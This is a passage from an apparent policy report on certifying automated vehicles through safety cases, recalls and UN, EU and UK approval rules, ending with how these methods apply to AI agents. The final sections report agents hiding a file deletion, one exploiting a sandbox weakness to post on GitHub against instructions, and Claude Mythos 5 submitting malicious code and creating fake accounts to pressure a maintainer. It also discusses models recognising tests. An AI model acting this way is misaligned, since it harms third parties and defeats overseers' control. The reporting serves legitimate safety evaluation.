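The three problems from the parked-vehicle example recur in these cases, sometimes in unexpected forms. Nobody can write a complete requirement for driving, but Uber's left out people crossing the road away from crosswalks, which happens every day and would be in any scenario catalogue. The Tempe crash therefore suggests that a developer can overlook something ordinary when nobody outside the company has to approve its list of scenarios. It is poor evidence that driving is too complicated to specify.

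Cruise's rule shows how hard it is to judge a rule by reading it. A reviewer who read that the car should clear the lane after a side impact would probably have approved. A reviewer asked only how to prevent false alarms would probably have approved Uber's one-second delay too. Each rule solved a real problem, and its danger became clear only in a situation the reviewer would have had to imagine.

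The Waymo case is mainly about testing. The law was complete enough and everyone understood it, but an update to one part of the software changed which of two existing rules controlled the car. A test of the prediction software alone could have shown an improvement. To find out that the car would drive off, engineers had to test the whole car in front of a stopped bus, in enough different positions. Even those tests would not have covered the assistant's wrong answer in January unless they also included people making mistakes.

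A formal rule would still have been useful, because software could have checked every recorded drive against it and flagged each violation without waiting for a ticket. Such a check would not have helped Cruise much, because the car was following its rule.

### Recalls as corrections

Recalls can correct a specification quickly. Waymo owns all its cars, and it updated 3,067 of them in under two weeks, before it had filed the recall. One good fix improves the whole fleet, not just one driver, as a traffic ticket does. But until a fix works, every car with the same software can repeat the same violation. An assistant chief of the Austin school district's police told the Texas Tribune that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, but "the Waymos were not learning".

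The maker also diagnoses the fault, writes the fix and tests it. In the school-bus case, Waymo had installed its fix almost a year before NHTSA began reviewing whether it was adequate. In November 2025, the school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during the hours students ride the buses, and Waymo refused. Keeping them off the road would have protected students however many faults there were, because it did not depend on a correct diagnosis. Narrowing the ODD in this way is often the safer first response, though the operator loses business.

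Recalls usually address the situation that exposed the fault. Waymo's 2025 recall dealt with school buses. In 2026 the company again recalled thousands of cars, and suspended freeway service, after some had driven through construction zones at speed. Each recall adds a case to the specification but can't show how many are still missing.

### How common the faults are

A single well-investigated case proves that a gap exists and can show in detail how it arose. The Tempe report is therefore very informative, even though the fleet had driven far too few miles to give a useful fatality rate. Estimating how often the same gap causes trouble also requires a count of the times the car handled the same situation correctly.

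Waymo said in December 2025 that its fix had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). This could be true, depending on how often its cars encounter stopped buses. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers, and on 12 January five other vehicles passed the same bus as the Waymo car. If Waymo's cars accounted for one in every 100 encounters with stopped buses, their proportionate share would be about 70 passes a year, and 25 would be a good record. At one in 1,000, their share would be about 7, and 25 would be a very poor record.

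In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. Even if the answer showed that the cars rarely pass one, that would not settle whether they are good enough, because a competent and careful driver never does.

The number of known cases also depends heavily on monitoring. Austin has cameras on all 519 of its school buses. A district without cameras could have had just as many violations without knowing about them.

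## Safety cases, audits and what approval authorities require

Proofs, scenario tests, model drivers and crash records each leave something unchecked, so somebody has to decide whether they are enough together. A safety case sets out the reasons for that decision. *The Open Safety Case Framework* (2024) divides a safety case into claims about the system, evidence, and an argument that explains how the evidence supports the claims. Engineers split each claim into smaller ones until a test result or an analysis can support each one directly.

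Safety cases are now central to the law on driverless cars. The UN's new rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's management system and monitoring on the road than on fixed tests with pass marks, as a co-chair of the drafting group explained in a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

### A safety case for one street

Suppose a company wants to run a driverless shuttle along a street lined with parked vehicles. The ODD is daylight and dry weather, and the shuttle never exceeds 5 m/s (18 km/h) on this street. The company's top claim is that the shuttle poses no unreasonable risk to people who step out from between the parked vehicles. The company supports this claim with four sub-claims.

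| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The shuttle can stop within 4.1 m | Proof from the speed limit | It reacts within 0.5 s and brakes at 8 m/s² |
| It reacts within 0.5 s | 3,000 tests with dummies, none late | Real pedestrians are as easy to detect as the dummies |
| It brakes at 8 m/s² | Brake tests on this street | The road is dry |
| People rarely step out less than 4.1 m ahead | Roadside cameras: 2 cases in 100,000 passing vehicles | The street stays the same |

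The proof covers everyone who steps out more than 4.1 metres ahead, but it assumes a reaction time that only tests can support. If 3,000 tests produce no late reaction, the 3/*n* rule gives 95% confidence that the shuttle reacts late less than once in 1,000 cases. Suppose the cameras also recorded 50 people who stepped out between 4.1 and 10 metres ahead. Late reactions to such people would cause at most about one collision in 2 million passes. People who step out too close could cause about one collision in 50,000 passes, 40 times as many.

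This calculation shows the company that more perception tests would hardly reduce the total risk, whereas slowing to 3 m/s would cut the stopping distance to 2.1 metres.

Someone still has to judge whether one collision in 50,000 passes, at 18 km/h or less, is a reasonable risk. If the shuttle passes 100 times a day, that is one collision every 500 days. The figure comes from only two recorded cases, so the true rate could be three times as high.

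A good safety case also includes the arguments against it, which safety engineers call defeaters. Suppose a reviewer notices that the company ran its cameras only during the school holidays. The fourth sub-claim then has no support for term time. The company can record again during term, keep the shuttle off the street when children are going to and from school, or give up the claim.

A single confidence figure calculated from the sub-claims leaves out the chance that the list of sub-claims is incomplete. If each of the four independently had a 95% chance of being true, there would be an 81% chance that all four were true. But this list omits people opening car doors, and no amount of evidence for the four sub-claims would reveal that omission.

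The company also depends on people it does not control, such as a council that might add a loading bay or resurface the road with a more slippery material. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) observes that no single organisation is responsible for ensuring that all the parts of such a system work together to avoid harm. The company's safety case therefore contains assumptions about roads, networks and other vehicles that perhaps nobody is checking.

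### What the standards add

Several standards help engineers find what a case like this leaves out. NHTSA's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) groups three of them as process measures, meaning ways to reduce risk during design and development: functional safety, the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) and UL 4600. They guide the developer's work but don't give an inspector a test that the car can pass or fail.

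ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, sets out a repeated search for hazards. Engineers describe what the system should do, identify how it could cause harm, and look for weaknesses in the specification or the sensors, along with the conditions that would trigger them. They then change the design or narrow the ODD. They test the scenarios they know about and look for unknown ones, for example by driving on public roads or randomising a simulation. If they find a new hazard, they return to an earlier step.

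A trial drive of the shuttle might reveal a wheelchair user leaving a van by its side door. The engineers would add that scenario, test it and search again. They would stop when they judged the remaining risk low enough. That judgment is difficult because a month without discoveries can mean either that few hazards remain or that the engineers are looking in the wrong places.

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020 with Koopman as its principal author, gives long lists of prompts, which are topics that a safety case must either address or justify leaving out. It sets no pass marks. A prompt about people near a car that has just crashed might have led Cruise's engineers to ask whether someone could be underneath. Working from prompts is more useful than starting with nothing, but the people who write them can also overlook things.

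The standard also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that can show that a claim or an assumption is false. The shuttle company assumed that two people in 100,000 passes would step out less than 4.1 metres ahead. If the shuttle's cameras record five in the first 20,000 passes, when it expected fewer than one, the company learns that the assumption is almost certainly wrong even if nobody has been hurt.

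Choosing a good indicator is harder when the claim concerns crashes in general. In October 2026 the European Commission presented research that tested candidate indicators on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from an American driving study, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A randomly chosen crash looked more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 88% of the time when judged by the distance to the vehicle ahead (a score of 0.883). That is fairly good, but normal driving is so much more common than crashing that most alarms based on this distance would still be false.

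Two newer standards cover more of the safety argument. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, deals with learned components such as the network that recognises pedestrians. Developers following it set safety requirements for the model and its data, and show, for example, that the training data represent the conditions in which the car will drive. This avoids the need to define a pedestrian, though someone must still decide which pedestrians the data must include. ISO/TS 5083, from 2025, covers the whole ADS and describes how to combine the work on malfunctions, SOTIF and cybersecurity when designing and testing one vehicle.

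The University of York's *SACE*, a guide to assurance cases for autonomous systems, adds steps in which developers define a strategy for keeping risk low outside the ODD and demonstrate that the system follows it. The shuttle company would have to show what the shuttle does when rain starts halfway down the street, because the company can no longer safely assume that the shuttle will brake at 8 m/s².

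### How Waymo decides to release software

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò and colleagues, 2023), Waymo's unusually full account of its method, sorts hazards into three layers. Architectural hazards come from the vehicle's parts, such as a failed sensor. Behavioural hazards come from how the vehicle drives, and operational hazards come from running the service, such as a passenger leaving a door open.

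A later Waymo paper, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), proposes criteria for releasing a new software version. The criteria include collision-avoidance tests, predicted crash risk, compliance with traffic rules and how often the car obstructs traffic. The comparison with NIEON, Waymo's model driver, provides evidence on collision avoidance.

A separate criterion for traffic rules makes sense, because collision tests alone could have missed the fault that made Waymo's cars drive past school buses.

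Waymo also assesses the credibility of its own safety case, both from the top down and from the bottom up. For the shuttle, a reviewer working down from the top claim might notice that nobody had considered car doors, and a reviewer working up from the data might notice that the cameras had run during the holidays. This division of work is sensible, but Waymo chooses the criteria, produces the evidence and judges its credibility. Outsiders can read the method, but not the full case for a particular release.

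### The UN rules of 2026

In June 2026, the UN forum approved two sets of rules with a shared technical basis. UN Regulation 185 is for places that use type approval, such as the EU, Japan and South Korea. According to Inside Global Tech (2026), a law firm's blog, it is binding on the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says that each country in this group should start its own process to adopt some or all of the template, or explain in writing why it cannot.

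Regulation 185 is not yet in force, because the United Nations has given governments until the end of January 2027 to object.

Sidley notes that the rules took roughly ten years to finalise and set no single performance figure for cars. A maker has to satisfy several requirements together.

The maker first needs a safety management system, meaning procedures for finding, reducing and monitoring risk throughout the life of the ADS. An authority audits this system. According to draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs, part of the audit is verifying that the company's safety policy covers its principles and objectives, the risks of its work, who is responsible for safety, and how it involves staff in a safety culture. These checks don't require the auditor to learn how the car drives.

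The safety case must show that the ADS is free of unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Its evidence must come from simulation, track tests and public roads. *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026) explains that none of these methods is sufficient alone. The manufacturer must also show that its test tools are credible, which guards against relying on a simulator that makes the car look better than it is. Authorities can run their own confirmatory tests, which the *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) covers.

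After approval, the maker must monitor its cars, store data about their driving, and report critical and significant occurrences to the authority, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). These duties matter more for automated driving than for brakes or headlamps, because the safety case depends on assumptions about traffic that can stop being true.

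### Cars that learn while in use

An approval covers the software that the authority examined. If a car updated its software every night by learning from the day's traffic, it would soon drive differently from the car described in the safety case.

UN regulators addressed updates to AI software before they finished the new rules. In 2022 their working party held that a new version of AI software needs approval if it affects the features that the type approval covers, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Draft UN guidance from the following year, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, recommends that updates from AI not significantly change certified functions unless certification resumes. The car can therefore collect data for learning, but the maker should have any significantly changed version assessed before cars drive with it.

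Deciding which changes are significant is difficult. The size of an edit is a poor guide, because an update to one part of Waymo's software caused the school-bus fault. But a long approval process would have delayed Waymo's first fix.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Netherlands proposed in October 2026 that authorities audit how a company manages its AI, including its data, testing and control of changes, so that they would not need to re-approve each updated model. This would speed up repairs, but the authority would have to rely on the same internal testing that missed the school-bus fault.

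### What the new rules leave open

Regulators are already working on gaps in the regulatory text. GlobalAutoRegs lists several papers from autumn 2026, including one in which Britain found that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no instructions for assessing them and some assessment instructions correspond to no requirement. A manufacturer could meet every assessment provision without every requirement being checked.

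Japan raised the problem of end-to-end systems, in which one AI model performs the whole task from perception to decision. Investigators may be unable to reproduce such a system's behaviour or find the root cause of an accident. The Tempe investigation worked because Uber's software kept separate records of how it had classified the woman and where it expected her to go, but an end-to-end model need not produce either. Japan wants regulators to decide whether these systems need separate requirements.

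Another British paper, on remote staff, suggests that regulators may need rules for what a car does when the help it expects does not arrive. The Waymo assistant's wrong answer about a school bus shows that regulators should also consider what happens when the help is wrong.

The British government and its approval agency have also considered approving an ADS separately from the car, so that a supplier could sell it to several carmakers without a full assessment each time. They warn that suppliers might withhold information and that legal responsibility could be unclear. A supplier may know why its software brakes late on wet roads but not which tyres the carmaker will fit.

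The UN guidance that should settle many questions of interpretation is also unfinished. Regulators could adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). If Regulation 185 takes effect on schedule, authorities will be able to apply it for at least a month without agreed guidance.

### The EU's risk target

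The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* covers vehicles operating in a predefined area, vehicles operating on a fixed route between hubs, and automated valet parking.

The maker sets the acceptance criteria, taking account of accident data, careful human driving and the state of the art. A footnote gives an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 25 mph, the American death rate in the RAND report is about 2.7 deaths per 10 million hours, so the target is nearly three times as strict, though European roads are safer than American ones.

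Nobody could demonstrate this with road statistics before approval. By the 3/*n* rule, a fleet would need to drive 30 million hours without a death. At 25 mph that is 750 million miles, almost three times the distance Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver by June 2026. The maker therefore has to argue from simulations, tests and estimates of how often dangerous situations arise, and the argument depends mostly on those estimates.

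The regulation also requires a comparison with manual driving within each safety-relevant scenario. If the list of scenarios included wheelchair users, a car that cut deaths overall but put wheelchair users at greater risk than manual driving does would fail.

An authority spot-checks the safety case to see whether its argument is "understandable and logical" and whether the software implements it. It checks that the testing plan covers enough scenarios. It then tests the car on a track and in real traffic, and introduces faults to see how the system reacts. Simulation cannot replace the physical tests that the regulation prescribes. The maker's most confidential analysis stays on its premises, where inspectors may read it. The certificate for the maker's safety management system lasts three years at most.

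Some of the EU's driving rules still need interpretation. After an accident, the car must aim to stop and carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which means coming to a standstill in the safest possible place given the traffic and the road. Cruise's car was carrying out a very similar manoeuvre when it pulled over with a woman underneath it. An engineer could read the EU rule as requiring the car to stay where it is or to move to the kerb, and the text does not mention people under the car.

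Until recently, these rules supported only small fleets because they capped registrations at 1,500 a year for each vehicle type. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares for larger numbers, starting with valet parking. It limits these cars to 30 km/h, requires them to avoid hitting anyone or anything in their path, and has the approval authority set the pass and fail criteria.

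This is much closer to an ordinary vehicle test, and it suits a car park, where the car can nearly always stop. But the maker still influences what the test measures, because it specifies the "smallest relevant object" used in several of the tests. The regulation defines this as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. A system that could not detect a crawling toddler might therefore be tested with nothing smaller than a standing child, unless the authority used its power to require a harder test.

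### Britain, China and the United States

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds two stages to type approval, as the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026) explains. In the first, authorisation, the government decides whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. In the second, a regulator monitors safety data and enforces the rules, and an independent body investigates incidents. The transport secretary must also assess the self-driving fleet's performance every year.

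The act requires a statement of safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and their use should make British roads safer overall. The second aim concerns traffic as a whole, so an inspector cannot check it by testing one car. The annual review could check it if the government has good data on what the new vehicles replaced.

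In its June 2026 draft, the government decided against setting a higher standard than a careful and competent driver. It reasoned that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard, and that departing from the UN rules would delay cars that are expected to save lives. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents favoured the careful and competent standard and 39% opposed it. People in public workshops found the phrase "careful and competent" somewhat ambiguous and tended to describe good driving by behaviour instead of accident rates.

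British policy has moved towards safety cases because they let companies use different methods of assurance. HORIBA MIRA (2023), an engineering and testing firm, proposed that manufacturers submit a safety case report to the regulator instead of following one prescribed method, as long as they explained why their evidence was complete enough. According to Gardner, the UN rules will inform the technical requirements at approval, within the British system of authorisation and licensing. The government has not yet settled the details of authorisation.

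China has a national standard, GB 44721:2026. China's representative told the UN working party that the Chinese rules build on the draft global regulation and add more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs. More detail makes approval more predictable for manufacturers but also gives them more fixed targets to design for.

The United States is furthest from the UN model because makers self-certify their vehicles and need no federal approval of a safety case. In July 2026 NHTSA began updating its voluntary guidance on ADSs. The update may include chapters on safety cases, management systems, remote assistance and behaviour after a crash. Comments are open until July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

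NHTSA also plans a performance assessment for ADSs (rulemaking 2127-AM99). Performance tests fit American law more easily than safety cases do, because federal standards must be objective and two competent inspectors can disagree about whether a safety case is convincing. But a fixed set of tests would have the same weaknesses as any scenario catalogue.

### The maker chooses the evidence

The company seeking approval always writes the safety case. It chooses the scenarios, runs most of the tests and decides which doubts to mention. An authority could therefore approve a dangerous car because the document was persuasive.

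Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objected in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She wanted engineers to look for ways a system could be unsafe. Defeaters are meant to build that search into the safety case, but they work only if the people writing them want to find problems.

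Spot-checking whether an argument is understandable and logical offers limited protection. Cruise's rule for clearing the road after a side impact would probably have passed such a check, because its fault was the unstated assumption that nobody was under the car.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), commenting on the draft EU regulation, argued that authorities rather than manufacturers should set the acceptable level of safety, make it stricter over time, and count serious injuries as well as deaths. This would stop a company from choosing a lenient target, but the company could still choose favourable evidence that it had met the target.

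Independent assessors can help because they have no stake in the design, and an assessor who has reviewed ten safety cases will know what companies usually leave out. But independence does not guarantee a careful review. In 2006 a fire destroyed a British Nimrod military aircraft over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. An independent adviser had supported the aircraft's safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the case had missed the serious danger and that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for decades.

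Mutual recognition makes the quality of the first review especially important. Switzerland asked whether the competence requirements in Regulation 185 would also apply to authorities that receive another country's approval. Britain's representative replied that they apply only to the authority granting the approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs. One careless authority could therefore admit a car to many countries, and manufacturers would have some reason to apply to that authority.

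Confirmatory tests give an authority evidence that does not come from the maker. They quickly expose a car that drives badly, but they rarely find uncommon faults. If an authority runs 50 tests chosen at random from a large set, it will probably miss a fault that only a few tests in the set would reveal.

| Share of cases the car fails | Chance that 50 tests find a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Over 99% |
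| 1 in 100 | 39% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% |

An inspector can do much better by reading the safety case and testing its weakest assumption. For the shuttle, the test might use a child-sized dummy crouched behind a bumper. The EU regulation encourages this approach by having the authority order tests of specific points that arise from the documents. Even an inspector who does not believe the written argument can use it to find where a single test could prove the company wrong.

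The tests also need to be hard to recognise. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. The cars had passed type approval in Europe, and researchers who measured emissions on ordinary American roads helped to expose the cheating. An ADS has far more information about its surroundings than a diesel engine, so cheating would be easy if an authority always used the same dummies on the same track. Unannounced tests in real traffic would be a better check.

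The power to withdraw approval gives companies a reason to be honest, because they can lose their business after a serious failure. But withdrawal usually follows harm, as it did when California suspended Cruise's permits, and it depends on the authority finding out what happened.

Indicators could prompt action earlier if the safety case linked each one to a consequence. Waymo began installing its school-bus fix 44 days after its own monitoring recorded the first known violation. If the safety case had included the claim that a car waiting for a school bus stays stopped, the first violation would have disproved it. An authority could then have required Waymo to keep its cars away from school-bus routes at school times until it had new evidence. The monitoring and reporting required by the UN rules make such a response possible. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would have companies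 track indicators for the car and the management system, so that a slow response to a known fault could also count as a failure.

### Whether safety cases improve safety

There is little direct evidence that safety cases work. When Leveson looked for evaluations in 2011, she found opinions and instructions for writing them, but no data on their effectiveness. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil installations since the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people. Safety improved afterwards, but operators also changed their equipment and working practices, so it is hard to say how much the safety cases contributed.

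Waymo's crash record has the same limitation. The company writes safety cases, but it also has good sensors, long experience and a large testing budget. Nobody has compared it with an otherwise similar company that does not write safety cases.

The indirect argument is stronger. Several faults in real accidents depended on assumptions that someone could have written down and challenged, such as Uber's assumption that a distracted operator would take over in time. Once an assumption is written down, a reviewer can object to it and an engineer can monitor whether it holds. That benefit disappears if the company writes the document after making its decisions, simply to satisfy the authority.

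Researchers could test this by comparing safety cases with later serious crashes and recalls. For each one, they would check whether the maker had listed the hazard, missed it, or listed it and wrongly dismissed it. If makers had missed most of the hazards, authorities would have reason to put more effort into searching for hazards and less into reviewing arguments. Outsiders can rarely do this comparison now because makers usually keep the detailed evidence private.

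## Whether formal rules, test catalogues and statistics work for AI agents

A general-purpose AI agent carries out many kinds of tasks by taking actions, such as running code or sending email. Suppose a small company has an agent that can read its email, run code and make purchases. Staff ask it to chase invoices, compare quotes, tidy spreadsheets and order chairs. Anyone certifying this agent would start, as with a car, by writing down where it is meant to work.

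### Operating limits for an office agent

A car's ODD consists mostly of physical conditions such as speed and weather. The agent's would list tools, permissions, data and money.

| Limit | What software can enforce | What depends on meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Tools: email, a sealed-off computer for code, one shopping site | Block all other programs and sites | Whether the code does what the staff member wanted |
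| Permissions: send email only to existing contacts | Check each address against a list | Whether a message makes a promise for the company |
| Data: customer records stay inside the company | Block attachments from the customer database | Whether a sentence gives away a customer's plans |
| Spending: £1,000 a month | Refuse any payment over the cap | Whether the company needs the item |

Checks of the kind in the middle column can enforce many of the rules that specialised agents must follow. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, examined the rules stated in three benchmarks, one of which includes an airline-booking agent, and found that software could enforce 74% of them. Of those enforceable rules, 95% needed only simple checks, such as refusing to cancel a flight that has already departed. When the rules appeared only in the agents' instructions,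 agents broke enforceable ones in 20% to 78% of tasks. With the checks in place, agents completed at least as many tasks as before, possibly because a refusal prompted them to look for a permitted alternative.

The 74% applies only where someone has already written checkable rules. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security, and 85% contained no verifiable rules. The rest were all for specialised agents, and the office agent is not specialised.

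Researchers have proposed ODDs for many AI systems besides cars. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a German specification for AI on railways, and gives an example from welding. A model that looks for defects in photographs may work only at an acceptable brightness, with the part rotated by no more than 30 degrees and shifted by no more than 5 millimetres. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) is closer to office work. Its ODD covers the use case, data, customers, jurisdiction and cost of failure. It lists 52 candidate uses in nine lines of business, and the list is expected to grow. Under its proposal, an agent should also recognise when a request lies outside its domain, and then halt, refuse or pass the request to someone else.

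That is much harder for an agent that reads email than for one that inspects welds. Software can measure that a part is 31 degrees out of line, but it has no comparable measurement for an email. A message asking the agent to update a supplier's bank details could be routine or fraudulent, and telling which takes the judgement that the ODD was supposed to make unnecessary.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes new categories for describing the operational design domain (ODD) of general AI systems, such as who uses the system, because the categories for cars don't fit them. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) derives the ODD from data. For the office agent, this could mean treating last year's requests as the domain, which would exclude the first request of any new kind.

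The company could also narrow the agent's domain. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that this makes an agent easier to control but much less general-purpose. One configuration in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) combines high autonomy with read-only access. With that setup, the office agent could draft an order, but a person would have to send it. Even read-only access carries some risk, because an agent that can open any web page could leak a customer's name by including it in the address it requests.

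### Proving a spending cap

Suppose every purchase goes through a small program that keeps a running total and rejects any payment that would take the month's spending above £1,000. We can prove by induction that this works, as we did for following another car. The total starts at zero, and each approved payment leaves it at or below £1,000, so it never exceeds the cap. The proof does not depend on the neural network, so it holds however badly the agent behaves. This is the simplex architecture again, in which a simple, proven component limits what a complex one can do.

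Like the RSS distance formula, the proof holds only under certain conditions. The program must finish one payment before it checks the next. Suppose the company has spent £900 and the agent places two £80 orders at once. If the program checks both before recording either, both go through and the total reaches £1,060. Every payment must also go through the program. An agent that reads email might find a colleague's card number in an old message and use it on another site. The agent could also send an email that says "we'll take 500 units", which could commit the company to paying far more than £1,000 without any payment being made.

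"Do not mislead the supplier" is harder to turn into a formula than RSS's safe distance. RSS can calculate that distance because a collision depends on positions and speeds, which the car can measure. Whether a message misleads depends on what the supplier will believe after reading it. Suppose the agent writes that another firm has quoted £9 a unit. Software can check that the quote exists, but if it was for 10,000 units and the company wants 100, the statement is true and still misleading. An engineer could require the quantities to match, but the next quote might mislead because it has a different delivery date.

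In *Spec bugs*, Hollander (2025) uses the term "spec bug" for "a failure of the stated requirements to capture what we actually want". The invented rule about hidden pedestrians would be an example in automated vehicles. Hollander's company, Foretellix, sells verification tools for such vehicles.

### The case for guaranteed safety

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) argues for applying proof much more widely. In its approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification if the world model is accurate. The proof can set an upper limit on the probability of harm where it can't rule harm out. The argument is strongest for systems that could cause a catastrophe, because tests cover only the cases someone tried and a single missed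 case could be disastrous.

For the office agent, the world model would have to predict what a supplier will conclude from an email. Proofs that took less time or fewer resources would not remove this difficulty, because it comes from the model and the specification.

Sifakis (2026) supports parts of the case in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, noting that safety-critical systems need failure rates of around one in 100 million hours, which AI components alone cannot currently guarantee. Sifakis, who co-wrote the studies of critical driving scenarios by Li and colleagues, wants to combine neural networks with explicit reasoning. But Sifakis also argues that an agent's trustworthiness depends on both its behaviour and how it uses its knowledge to make decisions. A proof about behaviour alone would therefore not be enough to establish that an agent is trustworthy.

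Hong and colleagues make a narrower argument for proof, one that doesn't need a world model. In one benchmark, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of runs that broke a rule from 52% to 20%. That is a large improvement, but a company that fears a single irreversible transaction needs to rule it out. Ruling out specific actions seems the most convincing use of proof for agents today. It suits payments, file deletion and other actions that pass through a small piece of software. It does much less for email, which is also irreversible, because most of the risk lies in what the message means.

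### What 25 scenarios can show

On 1 December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. It includes a test of reward hacking, which means satisfying a task's checks without doing what the task was for. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and each variant runs five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in file storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

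Gray Swan tested 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A catalogue of this size is enough to show that those two differ, but not to reliably rank models a few points apart. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cheated in 4.1% of runs, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

It also can't show that cheating is rare. If an agent never cheated in 25 scenarios drawn at random from a larger set, it could cheat in up to 11% of the set, at 95% confidence. Repeating a scenario gives a better estimate for that scenario but adds no new situations. If a dangerous kind of situation makes up 1% of the set, 25 random scenarios have a 78% chance of not including it.

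The 0.8% rate also does not predict how often the office agent would cheat. If the agent did 10,000 tasks a year and all of them resembled Gray Swan's scenarios, it would cheat about 80 times. If only one task in 50 offered a similar shortcut, it would cheat once or twice. Importance sampling for cars also requires knowing how often dangerous cut-ins happen, but testers can count those in traffic recordings.

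Foretellix (2026) proposes planning agent tests with a coverage map, as engineers do for cars. Its example is an internal OpenAI model that was told to post its results only to the company's Slack, although the task's own instructions said to post them publicly on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the software that confined it, then posted the results on GitHub. At the time, OpenAI's public tests had 47 prompts for the general rule about whose instructions take priority, but none for confirming an irreversible action before taking it. They also had none for the clause about authority that a user delegates to a tool's output, which Foretellix thinks resolves this case. OpenAI says it measures agents' behaviour with internal tests.

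Scenarios on the map would differ in who gave the conflicting instruction, the type of conflict, whether the action can be undone, and how far into the task the conflict arises. For the office agent, three sources of instructions, four types of conflict, two levels of reversibility and three stages would make 72 combinations. If each scenario covered one combination, 25 scenarios would leave at least 47 untested. Foretellix considers such a map more manageable for a specific deployed agent than for a general model, and says that, on the AI side, the whole proposal is reasoning by analogy. Foretellix has a commercial interest in the method.

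Test design matters as much as the number of tests. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gave driving models two conflicting instructions in the same scene, such as turning left and going straight on. In 93.2% of the successful runs, the model did not also succeed with the other instruction, so it may have driven the same way whatever it was told. Tests of the office agent need similar pairs. Given the same inbox, the agent should order the cheaper chair when asked to, and order nothing when asked only to compare prices.

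Someone also has to decide whether the agent failed, which is harder than noticing a collision. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in coding tasks so that software can detect when an agent takes one. This makes the failure count more reliable, but only for the planted shortcuts.

### When an agent recognises the test

Vehicle testing assumes that a car will respond to a dummy on a track as it would to a person on a road. Volkswagen's engineers had to program their diesel cars to recognise emissions tests, but an AI agent can work out from small details that it is being tested.

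In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave several models a cybersecurity challenge, with internet access and some safety filters switched off. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Nine of these were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

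Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character. When questioned later, it often cited the project's instruction file for an AI coding assistant as a reason. Many real programmers use such files, so the file's presence was not evidence either way.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation. They restarted Mythos 5 just before it submitted the code and edited its summary of its earlier work to say that the maintainer was a real person and the internet was live. When asked directly after about four edits, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. When it resumed the task instead, it attacked in every observed run, even with 16 edits. When the researchers added a section saying "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

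A company could therefore quiz its agent on the purchasing policy, get perfect answers and learn little about what the agent will buy. The result also complicates Sifakis's proposal to examine how agents use knowledge, because testers would have to do this while the agent works rather than in a separate interview.

Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task.

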